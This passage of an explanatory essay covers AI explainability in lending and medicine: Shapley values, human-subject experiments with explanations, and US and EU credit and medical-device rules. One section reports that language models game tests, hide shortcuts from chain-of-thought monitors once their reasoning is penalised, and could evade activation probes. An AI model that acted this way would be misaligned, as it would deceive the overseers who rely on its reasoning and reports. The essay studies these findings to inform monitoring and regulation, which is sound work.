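Shapley values depend on a reference group as well, because they compare each person with an average. Suppose a linear model adds one point for every €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns €30,000. If the average applicant earns €40,000, her income gets a credit of −10 points. If the bank compares her only with applicants from her own town, who also average €30,000, the credit is zero and income drops out of the explanation.

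An honest bank might make any of these choices, but researchers have shown that a dishonest one can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues think an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations altogether. To check whether the explanations match the model, she would have to be able to run the model on cases of her choice, and with that access she could test for discrimination directly. Even with the code and the training data, she couldn't show that the bank had picked the wrong explanation, since several are defensible.

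The argument works well against Shapley values, but less well against a plain statement that the bank would have approved the applicant at 40 percent, which the examiner can check by running the model once. A targeted explanation also takes away much of the bank's discretion, because the regulator chooses which inputs the summary covers. The bank can still do as it likes with whatever the summary leaves out.

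Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants to leave the bank no discretion must forbid black boxes. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this. A bank could still search the Rashomon set for an accurate scorecard whose points are easy to defend in public. But the bank would be using that scorecard to make its decisions, so an applicant could read the real reasons from it.

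### Training a model on its explanations

If approval depends on the explanation, developers have a reason to change the model itself, as well as how they describe it, until the explanation looks right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a mild version of this, in which developers train neural networks so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make explanations less confusing, but agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations are right, because developers would have trained the models to produce it.

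Language models provide a clearer case. They often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that these shortcuts became more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

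Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26 percent rise. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

In a similar run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less, though it didn't take them less often. The experiment was small and wasn't part of any production model, and the size of the effect might differ elsewhere. But it shows how selecting on an explanation can make it a less accurate description of the model.

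The comparison with credit models is limited because a credit model doesn't write its own explanation. A separate program computes Shapley values or a linear summary from the finished model, so if a regulator rejects the summary, the bank has to change the model, and the new summary will be correct too. In the lending study by Blattner and colleagues, the regulated model did have almost no average link between credit limits and scores. Without regulation, a weight near zero would have suggested that the lender had little use for credit limits, but under regulation it shows only that the lender met the regulator's demand.

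A language model's reasoning is part of its output, so training can change the reasoning without changing the behaviour, which makes the reasoning a misleading description of that behaviour. The reasoning does have an advantage over a Shapley value, which has no effect on the prediction it describes. Text the model writes early on can affect its final answer, so the reasoning may be part of how it reaches that answer.

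Training on explanations doesn't always make them worse. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded three models when their reasoning carried more information about their output. Earlier training had made the models' reasoning less revealing, and it became easier to monitor in all three. Unlike Google's penalty, this reward doesn't favour reasoning that looks innocent. A regulator could apply the same idea to lenders by penalising explanations that fail to predict a model's decisions, instead of those that reveal something unwelcome.

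### Inspecting language models before release

A scorecard can't replace a large language model, so there is no readable alternative for Rudin's ban to require. To decide whether to release such a model, developers have to test it and inspect what they can.

Developers' own documents describe this mostly in terms of tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic says its testing informed the decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Sonnet 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has an alignment assessment, part of which covers cheating and overreach.

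In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI treats the ability to monitor a model as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The things it lists to monitor are a model's actions, its written reasoning and its internal activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. But OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write.

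Activations might make up for some of this loss by revealing shortcuts that the written reasoning leaves out. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies shortcuts. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, built probes to detect this signal. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input.

A probe could become unreliable, as the reasoning did in Google's run, if developers trained a model to avoid setting it off. They can reduce this risk by keeping the probe out of training and using it only to decide whether to release the model. A developer who tried ten versions and released the one with the fewest alarms might still have chosen the version on which the probe worked worst. But choosing among ten finished models favours evasion much less strongly than penalising the probe's alarms at every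 step of training.

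## Do people decide better with an explanation or a simpler model?

Readable models, such as scorecards, and post-hoc explanations both help only if the people who read them make better decisions than they would have without them. Researchers can test this by giving people the same model in different forms and comparing their decisions.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some people saw a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest saw only the prediction. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so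 differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions best, while those who could see all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst. Showing the weights therefore helped only when the model was small.

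People didn't follow the small, visible model any more closely than the eight-input black box, although they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. People who could see the weights were also worse at catching a serious mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. They stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

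Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy reading weights didn't notice the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no message, but made no significant difference if they did.

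A person can predict a model's output just by applying its rule, but to catch a mistake she has to know something the rule leaves out, such as how little a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment. Being able to predict the output serves the aim of understanding, because it shows that she knows what the model relies on. Whoever approves a model needs to know where it fails, so the ability to catch mistakes matters more for selection.

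The readable model did help the researchers find its flaw. They designed the strange apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But they were examining the model, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against expecting a loan officer to catch errors by reading a model than against giving regulators readable models.

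### Heat maps and biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on professionals in a 2023 *JAMA* study. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present in each of nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Six cases came with AI advice, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

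Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps should have given this away, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The advice changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

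| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased advice | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Compared with working without AI, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they received biased AI advice alone and by 9.1 points when heat maps accompanied it, so the heat maps undid about a fifth of the loss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. But the biased advice caused that loss, since accuracy fell further without the heat maps.

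This was an online survey, and the clinicians may have had little practice with heat maps. Heat maps may rarely help a doctor overrule a biased model, which would fit Ghassemi's worry about false reassurance. They may still help a developer look for faults across many X-rays, as they did with the metal token that Zech and colleagues found.

### Recent experiments with doctors

Later results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

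*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that compared AI with explanations to AI alone, which the Prescience study of surgery did not do. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with its prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, so nearly all the gain came from the prediction.

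Results may also conflict because some studies use much better advice than others. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let r be a doctor's accuracy in those cases and s her accuracy in the rest. Then

overall accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation makes doctors trust the AI more, so that r, their accuracy when the AI is right, rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and s, their accuracy when it is wrong, falls from 0.40 to 0.20. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctors' overall accuracy rises from 85 to 87.5 percent, although they catch half as many of its mistakes. If it is right 60 percent of the time, their overall accuracy falls from 70 to 65 percent. In this example, the explanation raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time.

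A study that uses only correct advice can't measure s. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone, and others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without an explanation.

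However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. A statistical adjustment for this still favoured the reasoning. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. (This check left out the cases in which the format mattered most to GPT-4's answer.)

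In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both GPT-4's diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but these figures don't clearly support that. Radiologists did much worse with a third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following its wrong first choice 80 percent of the time.

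The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's experience. Beginners have more to learn from a good explanation and are less able to recognise a bad one. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

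Explanations can help even when the AI's advice is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when lay readers of radiology reports and the AI were both wrong, seeing the AI's reasons moved the readers towards the right answer. The type of explanation may also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which non-experts made better judgments when they saw similar past cases, but not when the explanation highlighted important inputs.

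### Loan officers

Two field experiments in lending offer more support for explanations. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information its human evaluators had and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Neither extra information nor explanations alone enabled the evaluators to improve on the machine, but with both they reduced the default rate and narrowed gender gaps. The explanations apparently prompted them to connect the machine's reasons with facts they had overlooked.

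Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, also found that people and an algorithm together made better loan decisions than either alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they overruled it, but made them better at choosing when to do so. They were more likely to overrule it when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. Working with the algorithm, they refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

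These evaluators could check the explanation against their knowledge of lending and other information about the applicant. The 121 lay people in a small pilot study had much less to go on. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that their rate of over-reliance on AI recommendations about loans was 62.0 percent without explanations, 62.5 percent when they saw which inputs mattered, and 70.9 percent when the explanation was a prediction of how the loan would turn out.

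Loan officers may also prefer not to see an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. Participants were more likely to overrule the AI's profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. A bank that wants its staff to catch discrimination therefore can't just offer explanations on request.

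### Loan applicants

In the largest of these experiments, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as applicants and judge five credit decisions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published the results in a research note, *Credit where credit is due*. Three of the decisions were wrong. In one, the lender's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm refused someone earning £180,000 because of a single input. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

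One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Another saw the inputs it used and how much each mattered. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The results were approximately:

| Share of participants (%) | Data list | Inputs used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged false data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
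| Challenged reliance on one input | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Challenged ignored income | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Identified the most important input | 67 | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

As in the apartment experiments, people who knew more about the model were worse at noticing that it was wrong. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, instead of asking whether it was a good rule. Nearly everyone spotted the false data, since they only had to compare two records.

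The errors in reasoning were less clear-cut. Belton and colleagues counted these refusals as wrong because, in their own simplified predictions, the applicants would keep up their payments, which participants had to guess. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it compares explanations with each other and doesn't show that giving none would be better.

### What each asker needs

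These experiments imply four measures of a good explanation, each suited to a different person:

| Measure | Who needs it most | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | An auditor who must know how it will treat new cases | Ask her to predict its output for cases she hasn't seen |
| Spotting its errors | A regulator or hospital deciding whether to allow it | Plant faults in some models and count both the faults found and the false alarms |
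| Making the better decision | A doctor or loan officer who uses its advice | Compare her decisions with and without the explanation, using the same advice |
| Knowing what to change | A refused applicant | Ask her to choose a change, then run the model on the altered record |

The first and last measures serve understanding, and the second mainly serves selection. The third serves understanding when a doctor has to use a model that the hospital has already chosen. But a hospital could also use this measure for selection, by comparing how well its doctors decide with each model.

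Asking readers whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for any of these tests. In the credit experiment, the people who felt most able to challenge mistakes were not the best at it.

None of these experiments tested the last measure directly. Belton and colleagues came closest when they asked whether having fewer debt-collection accounts would make approval more likely. In each group, 86 to 88 percent of people answered correctly. But an applicant also needs to know how large a change is enough. In the invented lending example, the applicant might know that lower card balances help, but pay them down only to 60 percent of her limits without knowing whether that is low enough.

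## What credit and medical rules require

A US lender that refuses someone a loan has to give her its main reasons, and they have to be true. It doesn't have to tell her how far she must lower her card balances to get the loan. Other rules on credit and medical models require an explanation that satisfies someone else, such as a banking supervisor or a doctor. The consequences of a bad explanation range from damages in court to none.

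### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that takes "adverse action" must send the customer an adverse action notice with its specific reasons, or tell her how to get them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit.

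The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, summarised the requirements in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The lender must give all its principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, but if the real reason isn't on the form, the lender can't tick the closest one.

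The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason. A lender that scored the age of an applicant's car has to tell her so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain the connection. The rule therefore strictly requires the stated reasons to be faithful, but it requires little that would help her understand the model.

In the invented lending example, the bank told the applicant that her card balances were too high and that it would have approved her at 40 percent of her limits. The law doesn't require a notice to say how large a change would be enough, but this notice could still be incomplete. If her income had raised the estimated risk as much as her balances did, the bank would have left out a principal reason, even though lower balances alone might have been enough for approval. The bank needs to test the other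 inputs before it sends the notice. If it used the scorecard to explain the boosted-tree model's decision, it would blame her short credit history, which made no difference, and the notice would be false.

Lenders have some freedom in how they pick the reasons they give. For credit scores, the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, even when the model is a simple scorecard.

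Suppose the bank makes its decisions with the invented scorecard, which has a cut-off of 75. An applicant has two years of credit history, card balances at 80 percent of her limits, no late payments and six months in her job. She scores 5 + 20 + 30 + 5 = 60. The lowest passing score that anyone can get is 80, and there is only one combination of points that produces it. (The averages for all applicants are invented.)

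| Characteristic | Her points | Average, all applicants | Points at a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Card balances | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Late payments | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls short on credit history, time in her job and card balances, so the bank could list all three. It could also compare her with people who just passed and list only credit history. The shorter list is more useful to her because a third year of credit history would bring her to 80 points, whereas lowering her balances and staying in her job for a year would together bring her only to 70. Bordt and colleagues' complaint that a lender can choose among several defensible explanations therefore applies to readable models too, although an applicant who had the whole scorecard could work out the points herself.

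The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason.

A lender that breaks the notice rules may have to pay an applicant's actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

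### How a duty to explain became a bar on some models

Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit. Courts have also held that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. So the duty to explain was partly meant to change how lenders decide. In 2022 the CFPB applied it to the choice of model.

The CFPB argued that a lender owes specific and accurate reasons for every refusal, whatever technology it uses. If a model is so complex that the lender can't identify those reasons, the lender breaks the law each time it uses the model to refuse someone. The CFPB therefore concluded that the law doesn't permit lenders to use such models. It added that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own methods.

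On the CFPB's reading, a rule that serves understanding also limits which models lenders may use. Its test differs from that of Rudin's ban, which depends on whether someone can build a readable model that performs equally well. A lender couldn't use an unexplainable model even if it were far more accurate than every alternative, but could use a black box no better than a scorecard, as long as the lender could find the true reasons for each refusal.

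Many black boxes would probably meet this requirement. The bank in the invented example can run its 400 trees on altered records to check whether a stated reason affected the decision. The CFPB was warier of post-hoc explanations that only approximate the model, and said in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate them, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

Validation has to be demanding because the lender owes each applicant accurate reasons. Suppose an explanation method finds the true principal reasons 90 percent of the time. A bank that uses it and refuses 10,000 people a year would send 1,000 false notices. That accuracy might be good enough for a data scientist looking for bugs, but each of those 1,000 people would have a legal complaint.

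The CFPB withdrew the circular, officially *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency didn't question the content of any of the documents but had changed its policy to one of not issuing guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy noted in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawals weren't necessarily final.

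The circular interpreted a duty that was already in the Act and in Regulation B, so the duty still applies. I think the argument still holds too. If a lender must give accurate reasons for every refusal, it can't lawfully use a model to refuse people when that model makes accurate reasons impossible. But lenders can no longer assume that the CFPB would enforce the law on that basis, and a court would have to reach that conclusion itself.

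### Regulation B in late 2026

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B, none of which concern adverse action notices. Its *Regulations and policy* describes a final rule of 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

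A rule of 1 May 2026 reduced the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans. It removed the reasons for refusals from that data, but lenders must still give those reasons to applicants.

The April rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB's interpretations. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to stop the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

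The loss of the effects test affects the use of interpretability to select models. In Blattner and colleagues' model of a regulator and a lender, the regulator inspects the lender's model partly to reduce the gap in approvals between groups. The amended Regulation B prohibits such a gap only if the lender intended it or treated the groups differently.

Individual notices can't fill this gap. If a bank refuses more creditworthy applicants in one neighbourhood than in another, each refused applicant might get an accurate notice, but someone would have to compare the refusals to find that the neighbourhoods fared differently.

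States can add their own duties. Under a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). When they refuse a customer, they will also have to show her all the data the AI used and give her a way to correct mistakes.

This is close to the plain list of data in Belton and colleagues' experiment. Participants who read that list were good at challenging bad decisions but the worst at identifying the input that mattered most. A Colorado applicant will also have the federal notice, which should give her the main reasons.

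### How US supervisors treat bank models

A notice covers one decision, but a bank also has to decide whether to rely on a model at all. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies issued guidance on this, SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The people who have to be satisfied with the model are mostly inside the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes criticise a model throughout its life.

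These experts check whether the model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. To check the design, a bank can examine the theory behind some models. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

The word "or" gives banks a lot of freedom. A bank could examine its boosted trees with Shapley values, or it could compare their predictions with a scorecard's without explaining them. This resembles the comparison Rudin would require organisations to report, except that the bank wouldn't have to publish the result. The agencies do treat complexity as a source of risk and recommend closer oversight of models that matter more to the business, so a complex credit model should get more attention than a simple one.

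They apply the same principles to models that a bank buys from another company. The seller may keep the code, data or method secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design and performance. Rudin would count such a model as a black box, however simple it was.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise banks for failing to follow it. They can still act if a bank's poor model management leads it to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

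SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and helped write SR 26-2, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of such systems. In the same bulletin, it rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

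In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mostly for generative and agentic AI, that covers uses including credit decisions. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term that a recent executive order introduced. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among about nine factors that a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a use. The OCC also recognises that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law. But this framework sets no enforceable standards either.

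Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework doesn't deal with AI that refuses creditworthy people without a clear reason. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), one of the group's directors asks how a bank's processes can be credible if the bank can't explain a refusal. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already guarantees applicants the reasons for adverse decisions, and the OCC accepts that AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. Independent audits would add more, because auditors could look for faults that no single applicant can see.

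The ECOA duty may be hardest to meet with the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Suppose a bank let a language model decide loan applications and copied its written reasoning into the notices. That reasoning might not match what produced the decision, as in the Google training run where a model took shortcuts without mentioning them. The bank would need other evidence that the reasons were real. It could, for instance, change one fact in an application and check whether the decision changed.

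### Capital models in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) has much more control over the models banks use to calculate credit risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so that they can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. A bank can calculate the risk with its own model, called an internal model, only if the ECB approves it. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In June 2024, those banks used internal models for about 60 percent of their credit risk, or about €3.7 trillion of risk-weighted assets by the ECB's figures.

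A bank has a financial reason to prefer a model that makes its loans look safe. A hypothetical bank with €1 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 50 percent has €500 million of risk-weighted assets, so at the basic minimum of 8 percent it needs €40 million of capital. If a new model cuts the average weight to 40 percent, the bank needs only €32 million. The loans may be safer than the old model estimated, or the new model may be based on a few unusually good years.

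In July 2025 the ECB (2025) published a revised guide to internal models with a new section on machine learning. The section is meant to ensure that such models are "adequately explainable" and that "their performance justifies their complexity". Explainability lets a supervisor understand how a model reaches its estimates and ask whether they would remain accurate in a recession. The performance condition stops a bank from adding complexity that brings no benefit, even if the bank can explain the resulting model.

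The condition about performance resembles the interpretability penalty in the selection formula, but the ECB's announcement doesn't say how much better a more complex model has to be. If the bank in the invented lending example wanted to use its boosted trees to calculate capital, it would have to argue that an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.78 justified the extra complexity. It would also have to show that its estimates matched actual default rates, because estimates that were too low would leave it with too little capital. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the estimates match those rates.

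This selection rule is binding, because a bank can't use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements without approval. If the ECB refuses, the bank can use a simpler approved model or the standardised approach, under which the regulations set the risk weights. Refused loan applicants have no part in the process, and an explanation that satisfies the ECB may be a long technical document that they wouldn't understand.

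### What applicants in the EU can demand

EU applicants rely mainly on data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to an automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a February 2025 ruling.

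A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, automatically assessed her creditworthiness and found it insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and a long dispute followed over how much it had to tell her.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to get the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. But the company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

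The bank in the invented lending example did almost exactly this. Sending the applicant a printout of all 400 trees would have been perfectly faithful to the model but still inadequate. The scorecard is also a formula, but it fits in a small table and, with a short explanation, could probably satisfy the Court.

The EU rule therefore requires a fuller explanation than the US one. A US lender can give "age of automobile" as a reason without explaining further, whereas an EU applicant is entitled to learn something about how her data led to the result. Both rules require the explanation to describe what really happened. However, the EU applicant has to ask for the information, while the US lender has to send its reasons, or an offer to provide them, without being asked.

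Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court decided that a company can't refuse to explain on that ground alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the company's. So a judge may read the formula in private, and the customer may get only a short account of how it applied to her.

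The ruling concerns what a company must explain and doesn't forbid any type of model. But the CFPB's argument would also apply here, since a company can't accurately explain a result if it can't work out how its model reached it. Companies that violate people's rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for models that assess individuals' creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk unless they are meant to detect fraud. Before anyone sells such a system, its developers must make it transparent enough for the lender using it to interpret its output, so this requirement serves selection. A person seriously affected by a decision can also ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which serves understanding.

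Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In US medicine, a good explanation can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, sets four criteria for the exemption, and the software has to meet all of them:

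1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

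The fourth criterion leaves the doctor to judge the explanation. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is nonbinding guidance on how the agency applies the criteria, which are themselves law.

One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. These inputs are single measurements and facts from the patient's record, so the software meets the first two criteria. The third is a problem because the FDA thinks software that gives one specific output directs the doctor instead of supporting her. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the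 FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

The doctor must still be able to review the basis of the prediction. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends telling her the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should also show her relevant facts about the patient and what is not known. For example, it might show that the patient's high blood pressure and smoking raised the estimate, and that the last BNP result was a year old.

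Nothing in this list requires the doctor to follow the whole calculation. Much of it concerns how developers tested the software, the kind of evidence London wants doctors to rely on. A readable model still has an advantage. A doctor using the sleep apnea scorecard described earlier can check the basis of a result by adding up the points.

The FDA also gives two variations on the cardiovascular software:

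| Version | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses the original inputs but predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |

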